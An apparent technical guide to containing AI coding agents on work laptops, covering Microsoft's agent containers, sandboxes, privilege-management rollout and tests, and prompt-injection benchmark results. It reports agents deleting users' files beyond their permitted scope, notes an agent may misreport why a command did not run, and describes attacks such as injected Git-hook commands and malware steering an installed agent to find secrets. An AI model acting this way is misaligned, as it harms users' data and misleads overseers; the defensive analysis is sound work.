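However, agent accounts can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, and by default they can use any application installed for all users. Unless someone has changed the defaults, Windows lets every authenticated user modify files in a new folder at the top of the C: drive, so the agent could change a developer's code in a folder such as `C:\src` without asking for consent. An administrator should check the access lists of such folders before turning the feature on. Microsoft suggests installing applications for specific users or agents if others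 shouldn't have them.

On computers with Microsoft's own EPM product, Intune created managed profiles for these agent accounts and left them in the users folder after the agent had finished. Microsoft listed this as a known issue and said it was working on a fix. The leftover profiles are fairly harmless, but they suggest that nobody designed the two systems to work together. Intune presumably treated each agent account as another user. If so, an elevation rule written for all users might also apply to agents, and an administrator should test for that.

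### Microsoft Execution Containers

An agent workspace suits an assistant that operates desktop applications, but a coding agent mostly runs short commands in a repository and rarely needs a desktop. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software library for running agents and their commands within declared limits, can run both kinds of agent. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on 7 October (Exame, 2026).

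The agent's developer uses a JSON configuration to specify which folders a program may read or change, which network connections it may make, and whether it may use resources such as the clipboard. MXC translates these settings into the operating system's own controls and starts the program under them. In an example from CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a command may read the current folder but not connect to the network, and it must finish within 30 seconds. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the agent can't change its own permissions.

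Clubic describes four types of container:

| Type | What separates the agent from the user | Systems | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | Limits on a process within the user's session | Windows 11, macOS, Linux | Available |
| Session container | A separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Windows 11 | Available |
| WSL container | A Linux environment inside Windows | Windows 11 | Available |
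| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine | Depends on the version | Experimental |

On Windows, process containers use an older sandbox called AppContainer. A program in an AppContainer has a token with the user's identifiers and one for the container. Windows generally opens a file only if the file's access list permits both the user and the container. This is the "U and A" rule from earlier, with the container's permissions as A, and the operating system applies it to every file.

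In a session container, Windows checks only the agent account's rights. An administrator could therefore give the agent access to a folder that its user can't open, which would violate Microsoft's principle that agents must not exceed their users' permissions. Whoever grants the access has to check the user's rights too.

Session containers keep an agent that controls the mouse from approving its own requests, because the agent's desktop is separate from the user's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists this kind of input injection among the attacks that separate sessions mitigate.

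WSL containers run Linux tools, which are difficult for EPM software on Windows to control. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security monitoring product, can now show the processes, files and network activity in these containers. Administrators can use Intune to turn the containers off or limit which registries developers download images from, but limiting registries doesn't control what an agent does with an image after it is downloaded.

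A process container shares the operating system's kernel with the user's programs, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape. A micro-VM has its own kernel. NVIDIA's guidance on coding agents recommends this kind of separation, and the overhead may be modest. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on the project, cites documentation that puts one micro-VM's startup time at about 100 milliseconds and its memory use at about 100 MB. Starting that fast relies on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows.

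### Enforcing, learning and permissive modes

MXC has three modes, which differ in what happens when a program tries to do something its limits don't allow:

- Enforcement mode blocks the attempt.
- Learning mode also blocks it, and records it in a report.
- Permissive mode allows it and records it, as monitor mode does in EPM software.

Learning mode fully enforces the restrictions, so it can stop a developer's work. Administrators can use permissive mode instead to observe an agent before restricting it. Permissive mode leaves other Windows protections on, so the agent still can't open a file that its user can't open. Clubic says these activity reports are available only for process containers on Windows, so administrators of Macs and Linux workstations can't get them.

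MXC's command-line tools also have an audit option, which records what a program uses and writes a policy from the results. CodeReport Global warns that this option disables the sandbox. An administrator should therefore use it only with trusted programs, never to find out what a suspicious agent would do.

### Whether an MXC container is a security boundary

In the June preview, Microsoft warned on the project's main page that nobody should currently treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It said that some policies MXC generated were too permissive, and that policies on Windows could not yet deny access to particular folders or filter network connections by host.

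According to the developer's notes, Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. Windows process containers can now block access to denied folders, but the notes list no change to the containers at the time the warning was removed. The developer still recommends treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than determined attackers. GitHub describes Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC, as lighter-weight isolation.

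Microsoft makes a firmer commitment about some of the underlying Windows features. In its security servicing criteria, it lists the AppContainer sandbox and the separation between user accounts as boundaries it intends to maintain with security fixes. If an agent found a way to read files outside its AppContainer without permission, Microsoft would have reason to treat that as a flaw in Windows. But Microsoft would have nothing to fix if the agent's policy gave it access to the whole user folder. For most organisations, an overly generous policy is probably the more likely problem.

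There is little independent evidence about how well MXC resists attack. Origin, a security research site, found ten kinds of containment in the preview's source code, but it explicitly documented only how they work, not whether they resist attack. A commenter on the forum Hacker News claimed to have escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence.

Until better tests exist, an agent that handles sensitive data or runs untrusted code should have stronger separation than a process container provides. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, for example, runs the agent on a managed PC in the cloud. A compromised agent would damage a disposable machine instead of the user's laptop, but it could still misuse any company account it was signed in to.

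### Intune policies and separate identities as of November 2026

If the agent's developer sets the container's limits, the company that owns the laptop has to accept them. In October, Clubic reported that administrators would soon be able to use Intune to restrict Windows process containers themselves, whatever the developer had allowed. On 17 November, Microsoft announced that it was rolling out policies for containers' file and network access, but only for supported agents. *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout's (2026) guide to the announcements at Microsoft's conference that week, lists the process container controls as a preview and learning and permissive modes as generally available. Burgerhout found nothing about EPM in the announcements he read, so there is no sign yet that Intune's EPM rules and container policies will work as one system.

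Microsoft has a separate Intune policy, in public preview, for unapproved agents. It marks a Windows computer as noncompliant if a forbidden agent is installed, and another service, Conditional Access, can then block the computer from company resources. Neither stops the agent from running or reading local files.

The policy may also miss many coding agents. Microsoft's example identifies forbidden programs by their MSI product codes, which belong to software packaged for Windows Installer. An agent installed through npm or stored in the user's home folder may not have one. Burgerhout notes that Microsoft hasn't explained how its discovery feature works or what counts as an agent, and says he would test that first.

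Separate agent identities are less advanced. In June, Microsoft said Windows would give each session container either a local identity or one from Entra, the company's cloud identity service, and would attribute the container's activity to that identity. In October, Exame reported that the Entra controls for separating an agent's activity from an employee's would come later. In November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still said that Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions." An organisation can plan around separate local accounts now, but it shouldn't yet rely on separate Entra identities for agents on laptops.

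The same page describes a typical coding agent as running in the user's session, with its tool calls and code execution in containers. The harness may therefore keep the user's rights even when the commands it starts do not. If the harness has its own file-reading function that runs outside the container, the agent could use it to read a file that its shell commands can't open, so a buyer should ask which of the agent's tools the container covers.

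Microsoft also says that Windows can tag an agent's processes and tokens to show where they came from. This could help EPM software considerably, because a tag set by Windows would be better evidence of a process's origin than a file name or a behaviour score. Microsoft doesn't say whether other companies' software can read the tag.

### Separate users on macOS and Linux

macOS and Linux have no direct equivalent of the agent workspace, but an administrator can create an ordinary user account for the agent. On Linux, the usual method is to put the agent account and the developer in a group that has access to the project folder. The developer then uses `sudo -u` to start the agent as that user. The agent account should have no sudo rights of its own.

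The system then checks each file access against the agent's user ID. SSH keys are normally readable only by their owner, so the agent can't open the developer's. Some systems let every local user read other files in parts of a home folder, so the administrator should check those permissions first.

This arrangement needs nothing from the agent's maker, but it is awkward to use. Files the agent creates belong to the agent account, and the developer using the agent may be unable to edit them until someone adjusts the default permissions. Git won't work in a repository that belongs to another user unless someone marks the folder as safe. The agent also needs its own credentials to download private code or submit changes. Setting these up takes extra work, but it lets the organisation give the agent access to one repository instead of everything the developer can reach.

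### Sandboxes built into coding agents

Many developers will find it easier to use a sandbox that comes with the agent. When OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in 2025, its fully automatic mode ran commands without network access and let them change only the project folder and temporary files. Claude Code can also run its shell commands in a sandbox. These sandboxes limit what a command can do, but the agent still uses the developer's account.

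They rely on features that MXC also uses. On macOS, Seatbelt checks a program's actions against a profile. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file system. If the developer's `.ssh` folder isn't in that view, the program can't open it, even though the developer can.

The same operating system feature can support different rules in different products. On macOS, MXC can't allow or deny network connections by host name or address, and its documentation suggests putting lists of host names on a proxy. The developer's notes cite a comment by Simon Willison that Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which uses the same macOS features, supports lists of permitted domains. An organisation that chooses one product for all its computers should therefore test the rules it needs on each operating system.

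Default settings can also allow more access than they appear to. Docker, whose container software includes sandboxes for agents, warns that its default list of allowed domains contains broad wildcards. One of them, `*.googleapis.com`, covers many services besides AI models. An agent that needs only a model and a package registry could use a much shorter list.

### The shared project folder

A coding agent has to change the developer's code, so its container usually includes the project folder. This gives the agent an indirect way to run code outside the container.

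In one of Docker's sandbox modes, the agent edits the same files the developer sees, including build files and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before a commit). If a prompt injection makes the agent add a command to a hook, the command can't read the developer's private key while the agent is working. But the next time the developer commits outside the sandbox, Git runs the hook with the developer's rights, and the command can read the key.

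Reviewing the agent's changes with `git diff` may not reveal the problem, because it doesn't show the folder that contains Git hooks. Docker advises checking the hooks separately. It also has a clone mode, which gives the agent its own copy of the repository. This is safer, but the developer still has to review build files and scripts before running the code the agent returns.

NVIDIA's exception for configuration files in the workspace should therefore cover Git hooks and the settings of editors and AI tools. A Makefile or a test script is harder to protect, because editing it may be part of the agent's job.

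### Comparison with EPM

| Question | EPM | Separate account or container |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software have to recognise the agent? | Yes | Not once the agent is inside, but someone has to start it there |
| Which agents can it cover? | Those that its rules can identify | Those with built-in support, or those that someone sets up by hand |
| What breaks for developers? | Tasks that a rule blocks or holds | Anything that needs an undeclared file, program or network connection |
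| Who sets the limits? | The organisation's administrators | The agent's developer, the user or an administrator, depending on the product |
| How does the agent get more rights? | Someone approves a request, or a rule allows it | Someone changes the limits or grants access to a folder |

A container makes an agent much easier to recognise, but the organisation still needs a way to find agents running outside one. If a developer downloads a new agent and starts it in an ordinary terminal, it runs with the developer's full rights. EPM software can find such agents when its rules or behaviour score recognise them.

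In practice, MXC is limited mainly by which agents' developers support it. IlSoftware.it lists OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and NVIDIA OpenShell as supported in October. Microsoft said that support for Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast would come later. A company whose developers all use Claude Code might need Anthropic's own sandbox or a separate account for now.

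According to IlSoftware.it, process containers on Windows 11 24H2 also need at least build 26100.9278, and session containers need at least build 26100.9550. EPM products can cover a wider range of agents because they don't need the agent's cooperation, although they may miss an unusual script.

Containers are more likely to interrupt ordinary development than EPM software that controls only elevation. A test suite may need a database on another computer, a compiler outside the project folder, or a package cache in the user's home folder. If the container's policy leaves one of these out, the tests fail, and the error message may not show why. The EPM software doesn't restrict access to these resources and interferes mainly when the agent installs something or changes the system, which happens less often.

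It also matters who can change the limits. According to IlSoftware.it, users of the GitHub Copilot app turn the sandbox on for new sessions in a project's settings. A developer who finds it annoying can presumably turn it off again unless an administrator prevents this. The organisation sets EPM policies, and a standard user normally can't change them. Intune's container policies should bring the same central control to MXC, but only for agents that support it.

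EPM has a clear advantage in granting extra rights, because an administrator can approve one installer for one agent and leave everything else as it was. A container's permissions allow access to resources rather than elevation. Widening them may let the agent read another folder, but it won't give the agent the administrator rights needed to install a driver. Commenters on MXC have also asked for a sandbox that starts with few permissions and lets users grant blocked access later from a dashboard, without making the agent wait.

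### When to use both

A coding agent that reads outside material and runs its own commands should usually have both a container and endpoint privilege management (EPM). The container can keep the agent away from private files and unapproved network destinations, which EPM software often can't do when the agent has the user's token. EPM can then handle the few tasks that need administrator rights.

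The simplest way to combine a container with EPM is to keep elevation out of the container. If the agent needs a debugging driver, for example, it asks the developer, who installs the driver from an ordinary terminal under the user's EPM rules. This is a little slower than letting the agent request approval directly, but it avoids working out how a request from inside the container reaches the EPM software. The developer should check where the installer came from, because it will run with more access than the agent had.

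An EPM rule that protects the harness's settings from the agent can cover the container's settings too. For known agents with a reliable signature, a rule can also block any launch that doesn't use the approved start command. Developers can still run the agent, but they can't accidentally start it outside its container.

CodeReport Global advises developers not to pass API keys or production credentials into a container that runs generated code. The same advice applies to a separate agent account. If someone copies all of Ana's credentials into the agent's home folder so that its tools will work, the agent can sign in to the same services as Ana, no matter how well Windows separates their files.

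Some agents need only one of the two controls. An assistant that sorts files in a few folders doesn't need to install software, so an agent account without elevation rights is enough. If an agent doesn't yet support MXC and developers can't easily run it as another user, EPM may be the only central control available. The organisation can then remove administrator rights, hold elevation requests and turn on the agent's own sandbox if it has one.

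## Introducing the policy and testing it

Users soon complain when an agent policy blocks legitimate work, but wrongly allowed requests may go unnoticed for months. An organisation should therefore introduce the policy gradually and test directly whether it treats the agent differently from the user.

### The order of work

Introducing the policy starts with a list of the agents in use. Keeper's *Phased Policy Rollout Planning* recommends recording the approved agents and their expected behaviour before writing any policy, because otherwise it is hard to tell approved activity from unapproved. The software's own inventory isn't enough, since it shows only the agents it recognises. If ten developers say they use an agent but the inventory shows six copies, the policy will miss some of them.

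The next step is to remove permanent administrator rights. This should come before monitoring, because an agent started in an elevated terminal never requests elevation, so the logs would contain too few requests. Keeper warns that removing these rights without giving people another way to get elevated rights breaks legitimate work, so the rules for routine installations have to be ready first.

Keeper also advises removing rights from ordinary users before removing them from developers and IT staff. That order is sensible for EPM in general, but developers probably run most of the coding agents, so the riskiest agents keep their users' administrator rights the longest. In the meantime, the organisation can lower the agents' process tokens and hold their elevation requests.

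The agent policy then runs in monitor mode. Keeper's *Recommended Deployment Phases* suggests a pilot on 10–20% of endpoints that collects one to two weeks of data. For coding agents, a longer period is better if two weeks would not include both a software release and an agent update, since either could produce requests that the policy handles badly. Keeper's intermediate setting, Monitor & Notify, also tells users that the software is monitoring an action. According to Keeper's *Policy Status*, blocks and approvals take effect only in the Enforce setting.

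Monitor mode gives only a rough forecast of what enforcement will do. Suppose an agent installs a package and then runs 30 commands that use it. In monitor mode, all 30 appear in the log. Under enforcement, the software blocks the installation, so the agent never runs those commands, but it may try five other ways to install the package. The only way to find out what the agent will do is to enforce the policy for a small group.

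Tuning means excluding false matches and writing narrow rules for frequent, legitimate requests. These rules can easily be too broad. Microsoft's *Plan and Prepare for Endpoint Privilege Management Deployment* points out that a certificate rule can let any application signed with that certificate run with elevated privileges.

Some products also learn each agent's normal behaviour. Ping Identity's *PingOne Privilege Release Notes* (2026) say that behaviour-based enforcement begins only after the product has learned an agent's usual pattern. This avoids penalising new agents, but if an agent is already reading credentials during the learning period, the product may learn to treat that as normal. Someone should review the agent's activity during that period before relying on the learned pattern.

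Enforcement then spreads group by group. Keeper suggests batches of 100–200 endpoints a week, so a company with 1,000 endpoints and 150 in the pilot would need another five to nine weeks. In Keeper's plan for Command Line policies, which govern sudo on Linux, the second phase is misleadingly headed "Monitor & Notify", although its instructions are to switch to Enforce.

### What to measure and when to stop

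Keeper's guides list things to look for in the logs but give no numerical stopping points. The limits in this table are suggested starting values, not tested standards.

| Step | What to measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| List agents | Agents that staff report and the software misses | It misses an agent that a team uses daily |
| Remove administrator rights | Help desk calls and elevation requests per person | A routine task has no approved route |
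| Monitor | Matches, and the share that are false | More than one match in ten is false |
| Tune | Requests the policy would hold, per person per day | More than about 12 for a typical developer |
| Enforce for one group | Denied requests later found legitimate | More than one denial in twenty, or any that stops urgent work |
| Every enforced group | Requests that succeed although the policy denies them | Any at all |

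An average can hide a few users who have far more held requests than everyone else. Suppose a pilot covers 40 developers for ten working days, and the policy would have held 4,800 requests. The average of 12 per person per day seems manageable, but if 36 of the developers have six a day, the other four have 66 each and will soon be approving everything. It is worth finding out what those four do differently before enforcing the policy.

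To estimate how many denials are mistaken, someone has to review a random sample with the people whose agents made the requests. Counting complaints gives too low a figure, because an agent may find a workaround without its user noticing the denial. The sample also has to be large enough, because if reviewers check 20 denials and find no mistakes, the true share of mistakes could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 denials and no mistakes, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

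### Blocking an agent urgently

According to Keeper, a new policy reaches endpoints within about 30 minutes, or immediately if someone selects Refresh Policies in the Keeper software on the endpoint. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds could run 180 commands under the old policy in that time. An offline laptop presumably keeps its old policy until it reconnects.

A new policy is therefore too slow for an emergency. Keeper Security describes two faster controls in release 2.0. A kill-switch can halt a running agent, and revoking the agent's identity blocks it immediately. Keeper doesn't explain in the release notes how either command reaches the endpoint, so an administrator should time both during the pilot, including on a laptop with a poor connection, and check whether programs the agent has started keep running after it stops. If neither control works quickly enough, the administrator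 can disconnect the laptop and revoke the user's online sessions.

The kill-switch can also trigger automatically when an agent's behaviour moves too far from its baseline. Starting with alerts only is safer, because a false alarm could stop an agent halfway through changing a database.

The same delay applies to correcting a bad rule. If a new policy wrongly blocks a build tool, developers may wait another half hour after the administrator fixes the policy. Keeper recommends an emergency procedure for restoring critical access. Any credentials that procedure uses should be kept where the agents can't read them.

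### Testing whether the check is independent of the user

The clearest test is to run the same harmless action by hand and through the agent, and compare the results. Doing this as an administrator and again as a standard user shows whether the agent's permissions depend on its own policy, its user's rights or both.

The test needs two small programs that require administrator rights, for example to create an empty folder in Program Files. They should have neutral names, such as `alpha.exe` and `beta.exe`, because an agent might refuse to run something called `forbidden.exe`. The administrator then sets these rules:

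- Both test users may elevate `alpha.exe`, but the agent policy denies it.
- The agent policy allows `beta.exe`, but among the users only the administrator may elevate it.

If an agent request needs both the user's right and the agent policy's permission, the eight runs should give these results:

| Program | Test user | Started by hand | Started by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alpha.exe` | Administrator | Runs | Blocked |
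| `alpha.exe` | Standard user | Runs | Blocked |
| `beta.exe` | Administrator | Runs | Runs |
| `beta.exe` | Standard user | Blocked | Blocked |

Each deviation points to a different fault:

| Unexpected result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent runs `alpha.exe` for both users | The policy is still in monitor mode, has not arrived, or does not recognise the agent |
| The agent runs `alpha.exe` only for the administrator | The agent started with administrator rights, or the Windows consent prompt bypasses the agent policy |
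| The software blocks `alpha.exe` when a user starts it by hand | The agent policy also covers the user's own programs |
| The standard user's agent runs `beta.exe` | The agent policy decides alone, so users can gain rights through their agents |
| The administrator's agent can't run `beta.exe` | A stricter rule takes precedence, or the agent never made the request |
| The standard user can run `beta.exe` by hand | The user's own rules are wrong, so the test can't yet say anything about the agent |

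A run counts as blocked only if the log contains both the request and the denial. The agent's own account isn't good evidence, because the agent may say that the system blocked a program when the agent itself declined to start it.

Earlier approvals can also distort the test results, because Keeper's Windows software reuses them within a session. In September, Keeper Security fixed a bug that made one-time approvals for agents last 24 hours instead of the configured default of 240 minutes. Each test run should therefore start in a new session with no approvals still active.

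After the basic test works, the administrator can repeat the `alpha.exe` runs under harder conditions:

- The agent starts the program through a PowerShell script.
- The agent starts a helper, which starts the program and exits.
- The agent types the command into the user's own terminal.
- The user starts the agent from an elevated terminal.
- The agent has just updated itself.
- The computer is under heavy load.

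Heavy load matters because the Linux monitoring in Keeper's September release has what the company calls "timeout and fail-open safety", which presumably means that a program may run if the software takes too long to decide. Failing open keeps the computer usable, but an administrator should know how often it happens.

Each case is also worth running twice in a row. Keeper Security's list of August improvements says the software now consistently classifies and logs consecutive calls to the same application as agent access, which suggests that it did not always do so before. The whole test takes perhaps an hour, and repeating it after every major EPM update would catch this kind of fault.

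### What the log has to show

Suppose Ana's agent installs a driver and her laptop stops working. An investigator needs to know whether Ana or the agent started the installer, and who allowed it. A useful log entry answers these questions:

| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whose account did the request use? | Ana |
| Agent | Which agent and version made it? | Claude Code, with its version number |
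| Process ancestry | How does the request lead back to the agent? | Claude Code, PowerShell, `driver-setup.exe` |
| Action | What exactly did it try to do? | The full command line and file hash |
| Rule | Which policy decided, and in which mode? | "Agent drivers", version 7, Enforce |
| Outcome | What happened? | Held, then allowed |
| Approver | Who allowed it, when and for how long? | Ben, 14:32, one launch |

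The user field alone can't show whether Ana or an agent in her account started a process. BeyondTrust's *ePO Endpoint Privilege Management Database Events* lists a field for the security identifier of the user who started the process, and this identifier is the same for both. The process ancestry distinguishes them, so the log has to record it at the time. An investigator can't reconstruct it a week later from process IDs that the system has since reused.

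An empty field is also hard to interpret. BeyondTrust says that no event fills every field, and its *ECS Events* explains that the software fills some optional fields only if it can obtain the data for that event. A missing agent name may therefore mean that no agent was involved or that the software couldn't identify one. The independence test shows which fields the software fills in practice.

Test results are easier to interpret when each outcome has its own event code. BeyondTrust's *Events in Endpoint Privilege Management for Windows* lists event 100 for a process that started with administrator rights added to its token, and event 103 for one that started with those rights removed. BeyondTrust's *Events in Privilege Management for macOS* lists event 116 for a process the software blocked and event 120 for one the user cancelled. If the agent's attempt to run `alpha.exe` on a Mac produces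 event 120, the user stopped it, and the policy might have allowed it.

One request can also produce several audit events, which need a shared identifier. Keeper Security says that every agent request on Windows has had one since August. The September release made these identifiers and the recorded ancestry more consistent, so older logs may be less reliable.

Many companies copy such events to a central system for searching security logs. Keeper's *Event Descriptions* lists one event for a new approval request and another for a change in its status. The second contains the approver's username, and both contain the request's identifier, which an analyst has to use to join them. In these messages, "agent" means Keeper's software on the endpoint, so an analyst who reads that an agent created an approval request could easily think an AI agent made it, even if a person did.

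The events listed there for endpoint privilege management cover registration, policy changes, groups and approvals, but not individual actions by AI agents. Keeper Security describes a separate audit trail for those actions. An administrator should check that both sets of records reach the central system, because a record of an approval is of little use without a record of the action it allowed.

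Detailed logs can contain secrets. A command line may include a password, and Keeper's agent logs can include prompts and responses, although the software redacts sensitive fields. Until the August release, Keeper's logs could also contain elevation tokens. Only the people who investigate incidents should have access to the logs, and the agents should have none.

### What the May 2026 government guidance asks for

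CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers agents in general, with examples from procurement and customer support, so an administrator has to work out how to apply it to a laptop.

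| What the guidance asks for | How far EPM provides it |
|---|---|
| The minimum privileges for the task | EPM limits elevation and the actions it intercepts, but the user's other rights remain |
| A distinct identity for each agent, with its own keys or certificates | Keeper issues an identity, but the agent may still run in the user's account |
| Authorisation of each request at runtime, through a central decision point | Keeper checks requests on the endpoint against a stored copy of the policy |
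| Temporary credentials for privileged actions | Temporary elevation is similar, but doesn't replace passwords and keys already on the laptop |
| Human approval before high-impact actions | EPM can hold the requests it intercepts |
| No changes by agents to their own privileges | This depends on whether the agent can edit its settings |

The guidance explains why authorising an agent only at startup is not enough. In one of its examples, an agent that handles support tickets keeps using authorisation decisions made when it started. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent can then use sensitive account functions. A four-hour approval on a laptop is a milder case of the same problem, because the agent's situation can change while the approval lasts.

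In another example, an organisation gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because only its own permissions are checked, not the insider's. The `beta.exe` runs detect this fault.

The guidance also says that people, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. The simplest way to approach this on a laptop is to send each log entry to another computer immediately. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again mentioned logging, alerts and a way to halt agents.

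The guidance supports a gradual rollout in which agents get more access and autonomy as the organisation gains experience, and less after failures. But it is stricter than most EPM vendors about what agents should do. It tells organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A coding agent that has all of a developer's rights on their laptop does not meet that standard.

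The security agencies that made these recommendations don't report measurements of how much each one helps. They also warn that methods for evaluating agents are still developing and that small changes in wording can affect the results.

### Published tests of privilege policies for agents

Researchers have tested privilege policies for agents, mostly by checking tool calls. Several of these tests use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and plants hostile instructions in the data it reads. The benchmark measures the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

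Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task. If the user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to their own Slack account, the policy allows reading 20 emails and messaging only that account. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't mention. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy, and a logic solver checks whether each one adds permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add any need approval.

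With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with Progent. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy changes needed approval.

The main results assume a careless user who approves every change. When the researchers instead simulated a careful reviewer who always rejected malicious recipients, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. People did much worse than that reviewer in the studies of approval prompts, so the 1.0% from the main results is the more useful figure for an ordinary workplace.

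Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell these apart without already knowing which tools to trust. An organisation does know which tools it has approved. With handwritten rules, attack success on ASB also fell to 0%.

Newer models leave less for a policy to prevent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition. No attack succeeded even without a defence. A strict list of permitted actions still blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which cut task completion from 100% to 80%.

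*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a newer system, APC, using the same model and handwritten policies. Neither system allowed any successful attacks, and they completed similar numbers of tasks.

| Test | Attack success, without and with the policy | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent on ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
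| *aiAuthZ* on AgentDojo banking, two 2026 models | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% without an attack |
| Progent in *Bounded Agents* | 0% with the policy | Under attack, 59.7% in banking and 88.5% in office work |
| APC in *Bounded Agents* | 0% with the policy | Under attack, 58.8% in banking and 86.7% in office work |

The zeros need caution because, with only 20 attempts, a true success rate of nearly 14% could still produce no successes. The results also depend on which attacks are used. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of repeating a fixed set. The model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, protected by a filter for hostile text, resisted every fixed attack, but 8.2% of the generated attacks succeeded. The filter also cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. It is not a privilege policy, but the attack results show that a fixed test can make a defence look complete.

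*AutoDojo* also found that vague tasks are riskier. On banking tasks run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open and 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task. An organisation testing an agent policy should therefore include requests such as "set up this project" as well as precise commands.

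None of these studies tests an EPM product. A rule can check a payment's recipient and amount, but it has much less to check in a command that starts a script. EPM software also has to recognise the agent and trace its programs, which a check on tool calls doesn't have to do. The studies make it plausible that a narrow policy stops many attacks, but their percentages can't be used to predict how well Keeper's or BeyondTrust's software would do.

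Keeper Security's release notes describe features and fixes but give no detection or blocking rates. A buyer should ask any vendor for independent test results for its agent features, including how many legitimate tasks failed.

An organisation can also run a small trial on disposable computers. It could give an agent the same 20 development tasks with and without the policy, and plant harmless instructions in some of the files, such as one to create an empty administrator-owned folder. This would reveal serious faults and show roughly how much of the development work the policy prevents. The trial would be too small to establish a low attack success rate, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed takes about 300 attempts without a success.

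## What the check cannot see or stop

An agent policy can pass every test of its independence from the user's rights and still not prevent most of the damage an agent could do, because most of that damage requires no administrator rights. The most valuable things on a work laptop are usually the user's files and access to online services, and a standard user has both.

### Damage within ordinary rights

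Deleting your own files takes no special rights on any operating system. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in telling such stories, has collected cases of agents destroying their users' files. In one from November 2025, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`, which is also the shell's shorthand for the home directory. When the agent tried to remove the folder, its command applied to the developer's entire home directory. In another, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to deal only with temporary Office files. It deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files.

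Attackers can deliberately stay within ordinary rights, which leaves an elevation policy with no request to check. Docker also describes malware that looks for an AI agent already installed on the computer and prompts it to search the home directory for files whose names suggest keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, and to list where they are. The malware tells the agent not to use sudo, because a password prompt might alert the user. It then steals the files itself.

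Developers' laptops usually hold many credentials that an agent could find. Express Computer reports that laptops in GitGuardian's beta programme held an average of 150 secrets, such as keys, tokens and passwords. Private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets, and credentials for cloud, identity and secret management services another 22%. GitGuardian sells software that looks for exposed credentials, and its beta customers may not be typical, but an agent can do a lot of damage with just one powerful token.

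Of the secrets GitGuardian found, 40% were in the directories and logs of AI tools. File rules can't protect these as easily as the `.ssh` folder, because an agent may stop working if it can't read its own session history.

Removing administrator rights and checking individual actions therefore give very different results:

| Harmful action | Effect of removing administrator rights | What a policy on the agent's actions can do |
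|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite the user's documents | None | Keep the agent out of named folders, or hold delete commands |
| Read a saved key or token | None | Block the credential files that someone has listed |
| Call an online service with that token | None | Hold the program that makes the call, if the agent starts one |
| Misuse a service the agent is already signed in to | None | Check the tool call in the harness; EPM software may have nothing to intercept |
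| Install a driver or stop a protected system service | Usually prevents it | Block or hold the elevation request |

In the first three rows, the policy works only if its author guessed correctly which files and programs would matter. A rule that holds the `rm` command, for example, doesn't cover a delete function inside the agent's own program.

### Gaps the vendors document

Delinea and BeyondTrust both publish lists of what their EPM products don't do, and these are among the most useful pages in their documentation. Most of the missing functions have a known substitute.

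| What the EPM software misses | Control to use instead | What the substitute leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File access by Node.js programs | Access lists, or blocking the agent at launch | Access lists can't separate an agent from a user who shares its account |
| Processes inside WSL or Docker | Restrictions on starting either one, or monitoring inside them | Developers who need them will need exceptions |
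| Network traffic | A firewall or secure web gateway | Harmful requests to permitted sites |
| Sensitive data leaving the computer | Data loss prevention (DLP) software | Data the agent has reworded or summarised |
| Prompts and model replies | A company gateway for model traffic, or logs from the harness | Someone still has to decide which text is dangerous |
| Registry changes and encryption of the user's files | Access lists for the registry, backups for the files | Work done since the last backup |

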